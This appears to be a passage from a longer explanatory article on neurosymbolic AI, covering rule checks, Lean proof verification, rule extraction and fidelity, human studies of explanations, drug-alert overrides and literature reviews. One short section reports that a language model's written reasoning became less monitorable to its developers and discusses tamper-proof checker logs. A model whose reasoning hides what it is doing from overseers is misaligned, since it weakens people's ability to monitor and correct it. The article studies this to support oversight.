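*Neurosymbolic AI for Safe and Trustworthy High-Stakes Applications* (2025), a technical note that has not been peer reviewed, argues for enforcing written rules. Its example is a network that recommends antibiotics for a viral infection, where they don't work. A rule forbidding antibiotics when the diagnosis is viral would catch the mistake, and the system could show the doctor which guideline it applied.

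This would work if the network diagnosed the infection correctly and then chose the wrong treatment. If it misclassified the viral infection as bacterial, the rule would never apply. The rule could also do harm, because a patient with influenza can develop bacterial pneumonia and need antibiotics. The rule would need an exception for a second infection, and the system would need information showing that the patient had one.

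The note's argument rests on examples, and it reports no clinical trial. A trial could measure the benefit by giving two groups of doctors the same model and guideline text, with enforced rules for only one group. It would need to count both the harmful and the good recommendations that the rules blocked.

### A checker for mathematical proofs

Mathematics is much better suited to this kind of checking. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs. A small program within it, called the kernel, checks every step. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one can write the numbers as 2m and 2n and show that their sum is 2(m + n). If a language model wrote 2(m + n) + 1 instead, the kernel would reject the proof. Unless the kernel itself has a fault, a proof that passes has no invalid steps, however unreliable the model is.

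In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. OpenAI also published Lean versions of many of the proofs and warned that results without one could contain errors.

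The warning was justified, as OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point. Lean rejects sign errors, which a tired human reader may miss.

OpenAI also consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the results. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) points out that the consultation doesn't mean the group endorses the proofs. The group holds that people still need to understand machine-made arguments and take responsibility for what they publish.

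Lean doesn't remove the translation problem entirely, because someone has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the claim in the manuscript. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem about a − b may therefore be correctly proved and still differ from the one a reader has in mind. But the statement of a theorem is usually far shorter than its proof, so a mathematician can check the statement and leave the proof to Lean's kernel.

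*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) checks everyday reasoning written by a language model. It translates each step into logic and identifies the premises on which the step depends. Each additional step adds another chance of a mistranslation.

### Why most safety questions lack such a checker

Unlike "even number" in mathematics, "harmful advice" has no agreed definition, which is also a problem for guaranteed safe AI. Byron Cook, who leads the AWS group behind the automated reasoning checks, acknowledged a similar limit in *AWS's Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations*, telling Nihill that the method is less helpful with ambiguous questions.

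Many safety questions also depend on facts about the outside world that no proof can establish, such as whether a customer who wants a refund really left the box sealed. A solver can deduce what follows from the stated facts, but it can't discover an unstated one, such as a patient's kidney disease, unless a rule makes it request that information.

Mathematicians can also wait for a proof. OpenAI could leave out problems that its model failed to solve, and an unproved theorem harms nobody. A chatbot that withholds most of its correct answers, as Amazon's checks did in the paper's test, is little use to someone who needs help immediately. Sending the person elsewhere can also be harmful if the question is about an overdose.

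Exact checks are most useful for the parts of a system that are already precisely defined, such as spending limits, access permissions and maximum doses. A hospital can require its software to reject any prescription above a fixed daily dose, whatever a language model recommends. That check can't determine whether the patient needs the drug, or whether the model's explanation will lead the patient to stop taking another drug.

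## Whether readable rules help people, and what has been tested

A program that rejects an overdose protects the patient whether or not anyone reads its rules. But many of the systems described so far rely on a reader, who looks at the rules behind a decision and notices when something is wrong. The case for them then depends on three separate claims:

- **People can read the rules.** They can follow them and work out what the rules recommend.
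- **The rules are faithful.** They describe the calculation that actually produced the output.
- **Reading the rules helps.** People who see them catch more mistakes than people who don't.

Whether an explanation is faithful to the model, whether it is easy to read, and whether it helps people catch mistakes are separate questions. The fuzzy wine classifier's rules are faithful because they compute its answer, but hardly anyone would read 300 rules about 178 wines. A one-line explanation is easy to read but may be unrelated to how a network reached its decision. In experiments, people have understood a model well and still missed its mistakes.

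### Extracting rules from a trained network

Developers who already have a network can try to write rules that imitate it. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, in *Symbols and Neurons*, a review published in July 2026, define such rule extraction as a procedure that leaves the network unchanged and returns readable rules that behave approximately like it. A common version has four steps:

1. Collect many inputs, such as recorded traffic situations.
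2. Run the network on each one and record what it does, whether or not this is correct.
3. Fit a set of IF-THEN rules to these records, or a decision tree, which asks a series of questions and is equivalent to one rule per path.
4. Run the rules and the network on new inputs, and calculate the share on which they agree. This share is the fidelity.

Fidelity is how closely the rules match the network's behavior, including its mistakes, so it differs from accuracy. If the network fails to brake for cyclists, faithful rules must show that failure. Rules that included braking for cyclists would look better but would hide the fault that someone was looking for.

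A fidelity of 95% means the rules' output differs from the network's in one case out of 20, and those cases may be the dangerous ones. Suppose a network brakes hard in 300 out of 10,000 situations, and two rule sets are meant to explain its behavior.

| Extracted rules | Agreement in all 10,000 situations | Agreement when the network brakes hard |
|---|---|---|
| Never brake hard | 97% | 0 of 300 |
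| Brake hard if the gap is short and the closing speed is fast | 95% | 290 of 300 |

The first rule set has higher fidelity but is useless. A safety reviewer should therefore ask for a separate measure of fidelity in dangerous situations, including those where the network should have braked but did not.

Making the rules more detailed raises fidelity but soon makes them unreadable. A decision tree with five yes-or-no questions on each path has up to 32 rules, and one with ten has up to 1,024. Stan and colleagues describe the same trade-off across the literature, where compact rule sets miss unusual cases and larger ones are too long to read. Extracted rules often achieve high fidelity at a manageable size on tabular data, but on images they either become very long or cover only a small range of inputs.

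The rules and the network can agree perfectly and still respond to different things. A network might brake when it detects the brake lights of the car ahead, while the extracted rule is to brake when the gap shrinks. The two usually occur together, so a test on ordinary traffic could give 100% fidelity. The difference would appear only behind a car with broken brake lights, where the rule predicts braking but the network doesn't brake.

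Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, call this kind of mismatch a fidelity gap. They apply the term to LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that explain a single decision with a simpler model of how the network behaves on similar inputs. They consider such approximations inadequate where mistakes can cause serious harm, and prefer systems whose calculation produces the reasoning steps.

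The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin opposes any after-the-fact explanation of opaque models. If some rules describe a network almost perfectly, a developer could use the rules and discard the network. *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, by Michel-Delétie and Sarker, contrasts her view with a milder one, that such explanations are acceptable if users know their limits.

Rudin's advice is easiest to follow when it doesn't reduce accuracy. Michel-Delétie and Sarker report that the developers of many systems they reviewed claimed the best results yet on their task. This suggests that interpretability need not reduce performance, but the results are self-reported, and Stan and colleagues find that some systems with built-in rules still lose a few points of accuracy on real-world data.

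### When a model explains itself

Language models can provide another kind of explanation by writing out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text for signs that a model is doing something it shouldn't. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning that observers can learn less from it about what the model is doing.

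This gives researchers more reason to look for explanations that don't depend on the model's own account. Rule extraction can provide them because it works from the network's behaviour, but few people could read a rule set large enough to imitate a language model.

A separate checker's log is more practical. If an agent tries to exceed the $500 payment limit from the earlier example, the log records the amount, the rule and the checker's response, and nothing the agent writes can change these entries. The log accurately shows why the checker stopped the payment, but not why the agent attempted it.

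### McDermott's warning about names

In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and then believed that the program understood something. He suggested calling the procedure G0034 instead and seeing whether its author could still convince anyone that it understood.

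The test works well on rule traces. "The car stopped because it detected a pedestrian, and cars must stop for pedestrians" sounds like good reasoning. "The car stopped because G0034 was active, and cars must stop when G0034 is active" prompts the reader to ask what activates G0034. Both traces describe the same computation, but the name "pedestrian" adds a claim about the world that needs its own evidence.

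The usual reply is that programs need readable names because nobody could maintain one full of codes, and that a symbol's links to other symbols can justify its name. In Cyc, a hand-built store of everyday knowledge, "daughter" is linked to "child", "parent" and many other concepts. The name is justified if those links support the same conclusions that people draw about daughters.

This is a reasonable defence of Cyc's internal consistency, but it is less persuasive when a network supplies the symbols. As the examples of reasoning shortcuts showed, a network can swap two concepts and still satisfy every rule that connects them. To justify the name "pedestrian", a developer has to show that G0034 is active when there is a pedestrian and inactive when there isn't. Fuzzy terms need the same check after training, which may have changed the values that a set called "short" covers.

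### Rules, tables and trees

Researchers have often judged whether an explanation is readable by looking at it themselves. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) criticise this habit and summarise the experiments that compared different formats:

- **Tables.** In a credit-scoring task, people preferred decision tables to the other formats and used them more accurately.
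- **Trees.** In an earlier study of games, people preferred decision trees to tables.
- **Rule sets.** People described a model's decisions faster and more accurately with an unordered set of rules than with an ordered list.

No format was best everywhere, so the task seems to matter. The result for ordered lists makes sense, because each rule in a list applies only if none of the earlier ones did, and someone reading the tenth rule has to keep the conditions of the first nine in mind. In "IF the gap is short, brake hard; ELSE IF the closing speed is fast, brake lightly", the second rule applies only when the gap isn't short, although that condition isn't written in it.

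The words in the rules also matter. Stan and colleagues cite an experiment by Confalonieri and colleagues that found explanations were easier to understand when they used concepts from an ontology, an organised vocabulary of a subject. This is consistent with the difficulty of understanding rules extracted from image networks, which may refer to "feature 812".

### What makes a rule set hard to use

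Lage and colleagues wanted to know which kind of complexity makes rules difficult. They wrote rule sets by hand about the food preferences and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule, for example, recommended dairy or vegetables for an alien that was calm, or that was grumpy in the rain. The team varied three things:

- **Size:** the number of rules and the length of each recommendation.
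- **New concepts:** the number of combined conditions that came up repeatedly, either under a name of their own or written out each time.
- **Repetition:** how many rules mentioned the same condition.

In the braking example, a new concept could be "danger", defined as a short gap and a fast closing speed. It shortens every rule that uses it, but the reader has to learn and remember the definition.

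Participants worked out the system's recommendation from the rules, checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules, and decided whether changing one condition would make a difference. The team recorded speed, accuracy and how easy people found the rules. New concepts affected performance more than repetition did, and the pattern was similar across the three tasks and for both food and medicine.

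This suggests that designers who want readable rules should worry more about invented intermediate concepts than about mentioning "short gap" in several rules. Many neuro-symbolic systems rely heavily on intermediate concepts.

An earlier paper, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), recruited 600 people, 100 for each of six experiments. Accuracy fell as the rule sets got longer. In the two experiments on new concepts, only 77 and 73 of each 100 recruits were included in the analysis, mainly because people who got too many practice questions wrong were excluded. The results therefore describe people who could use such rules after a little practice, and a hospital or car company can't assume that all its staff could do so.

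A safety inspector has to ask whether a rule itself is right, but none of these tasks required anyone to find a fault in the system. In the checking task, if the rules recommend dairy and the system suggests milk, the correct answer is that the two agree, even if milk would make the alien ill.

### A clear model whose mistakes people missed

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice its mistakes. The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance.

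Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model that multiplied each feature by a fixed number and added the results. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either the whole formula or only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

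For each of 12 apartments, people first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were much too high. If a formula adds, say, $300,000 per bathroom, it adds $900,000 for the three bathrooms of a one-bedroom apartment. Someone who can see that formula seems to have a good chance of spotting the problem.

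In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood the formula. But they didn't follow the model's good predictions any more closely than the other groups did, although doing so would have improved their estimates. People who saw a formula also corrected the two bad predictions less than people who saw only the price.

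The team ran three more experiments to find out why.

| Experiment | Change | Correction of the model's mistakes by people who saw the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Prices scaled down to the US median | Again worse than by people who saw only the price |
| 3 | People made their own estimate before the model appeared | Better than in the first two experiments |
| 4 | Some people also saw a note that the apartment was unusual | Worse without the note; almost no difference with it |

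Studying the formula probably took people's attention away from the apartment. An analysis the team hadn't planned supports this, because people who saw the longest formula did worst on several measures.

The experiments used a pricing formula rather than IF-THEN rules, and the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the size of the effect could differ for trained inspectors. The results still show that transparency does not always help people find errors. They also suggest warning users when a case is unusual. A fuzzy controller could do this whenever all its rules fire weakly, since the input then resembles none of the situations its designer described.

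### When explanations do help

Later experiments also had mixed results. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients who had trouble breathing. On their own, the clinicians made the right diagnosis 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray behind its advice, which were irrelevant to the diagnosis, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without advice. This was not a significant improvement over the advice alone. These explanations were pictures, and clear rules might have exposed the bias better.

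Vasconcelos and colleagues, also in 2023, found that explanations helped under some conditions. Their participants solved mazes with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations did not reduce the number of wrong answers people accepted in easy mazes, but they did in hard ones, because checking the explanation took less effort than solving the maze.

This helps explain why the access-control tool from the last section made people so much more accurate. The original rules were also readable, but the hard part of the task was working out what they allowed, and the tool did that.

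Longer explanations can also make people too trusting. Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical software by Bussone and colleagues, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. People given short explanations or none relied on it less but trusted it less. Michel-Delétie and Sarker mention other studies in which explanations helped beginners but not necessarily experts, or made people faster but less accurate.

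### Drug alerts that clinicians override

Hospitals have used readable rules on a large scale for decades. When a doctor orders a drug, the ordering program checks it against the patient's allergies, kidney function and other medicines. A typical rule is: IF the patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, AND the doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, THEN warn of a bleeding risk. Any doctor can understand the warning, and it is a faithful explanation because the rule triggered it.

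Doctors in many hospitals still dismiss most of these warnings. Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in 2020 and found average override rates between 46% and 96%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

Overriding a drug-interaction alert can be the right decision. The rule may not account for the patient having taken both drugs before, or the doctor having already ordered extra blood tests. But if doctors override 900 of 1,000 alerts and 60% of those overrides are appropriate, they have still ignored 360 warnings they should have followed. Frequent irrelevant alerts make such mistakes more likely, because people stop reading the alerts.

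A hospital can make an alert harder to dismiss. In 2010 Strom and colleagues reported a randomised trial of an alert that nearly blocked orders combining the two drugs in the example. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% under usual practice. But the trial ended early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it.

This comparison is useful for runtime supervisors because the rule was simple and readable throughout. When the rule was only shown to people, they could ignore it, and often did. Enforcing it changed what they did, but delayed treatment in cases the rule should have exempted. The hospital needed a rule with fewer false alarms and a quick way to handle exceptions. Making the rule more readable would not have solved either problem.

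### What the systematic reviews cover

Individual experiments may not be typical of a field, so systematic reviews search for all the studies that meet stated criteria. Three such reviews cover rules and neural networks, and their criteria strongly affect what they found.

| Review | Publication dates | Sources searched | What a paper needed | Papers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stan and colleagues | January 2017 to June 2025 | Four databases, limited to English papers in highly ranked AI journals and conferences | Rules or other symbols that explain or constrain a deep network | 273 |
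| Michel-Delétie and Sarker | 2021 to 2022 | Leading AI conferences | Symbols with an active role in the system, and trustworthiness as a central aim | 54 |
| Guo and colleagues | January 2020 to January 2026 | IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and Google Scholar | A system for a high-stakes field that helps people verify, trace or correct decisions | 150 |

### Few studies with people

The largest of the three reviews divides its 273 papers into 79 that extract rules from a trained network, 71 that add rules during training, and 123 that build symbols into the network's calculation. Neuro-fuzzy networks such as DCNFIS, the image classifier described earlier, belong to the last group. Stan and colleagues conclude that studies with human participants are scarce and that researchers evaluate their methods in many different ways, which makes results hard to compare. They add that writing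 something as a rule doesn't guarantee that people can understand it.

The 273 papers are a selection from the literature. The team started with about 50,000 records and reduced them to 3,749. A program then grouped these by topic and picked 535 that were varied and typical of their groups. People read the candidates in full and kept 262, and experts suggested another 11 during peer review. The search had missed some important work, such as a well-known paper on concept bottleneck networks, because that work used different vocabulary.

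Because the program favoured variety, the counts are only a rough guide to how common each approach is, but they suggest a shift towards building rules in. Papers with built-in symbols rose from 46 in 2020–2022 to 69 in 2023 to mid-2025, while the review includes 37 papers on rule extraction from the first period and 35 from the second. The finding about human studies probably holds beyond the sample, since there is no obvious reason for the program to have excluded papers with participants.

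Stan and colleagues also advise developers to add rules during training when a property has to hold "by construction". This advice is too broad because, as they note, a rule added as a penalty in the loss does not guarantee the property.

### One paper out of 54 on safety

Michel-Delétie and Sarker looked for work on privacy, fairness, safety and interpretability. They expected interpretability to dominate, and 52 of their 54 papers dealt with it. Of the other two, one was about fairness and one was about safety, specifically how to run programs safely.

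The review also found that researchers seldom check whether an explanation matches how the system actually reached its decision. It cites five papers that tested explanations on users, but no standard way to run such tests. Most papers therefore argued for interpretability without measuring it, even though this area attracted nearly all the work.

The pair found only one safety paper, but their search could have missed others. They first searched titles for words such as "symbol", "logic" and "rule". They then checked other papers whose titles suggested a focus on trustworthiness, and kept those that used "symbol" or related words several times. A paper about shielding a robot might use none of these words. They also left out work on robustness, meaning how well a system copes with unfamiliar or manipulated inputs, because they found it hard to separate from ordinary performance. Much safety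 research is classed as robustness work.

The review is also out of date, as Michel-Delétie and Sarker say in their cover letter, where they blame delays in reviewing. In April 2026 it was on its third submission and still under review at the journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*. The count covers two years of conference papers published before most of the work on checking language models.

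### A review of auditing

Guo and colleagues found far more work relevant to safety because they searched for it. Their databases returned 195 records, or 191 without duplicates, and 150 met the criteria. To qualify, a system had to support at least one of three tasks:

- **Verification:** proving that the system keeps to a rule.
- **Traceability:** recording the reasoning behind each decision.
- **Correction:** changing the system's behaviour without retraining all of it. Shields are one of their examples.

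The team argues that current AI risk-management standards check whether a company has the right procedures, but not whether its system makes the right decisions. An auditor could confirm that a carmaker holds regular safety meetings without learning whether its cars brake in time. The criticism is fair, and explicit rules give an auditor something definite to test.

They go further and claim that auditing requires neuro-symbolic systems, which their evidence can't establish. They reviewed only papers that combine networks with symbols and address one of the three tasks, so they have no comparison group of audits that used other methods. An auditor can also test an ordinary network on labelled cases or put a separate monitor around it. To find out whether a rule-based record helps, researchers could plant known faults in a system and count how many the auditors find with and without the record.
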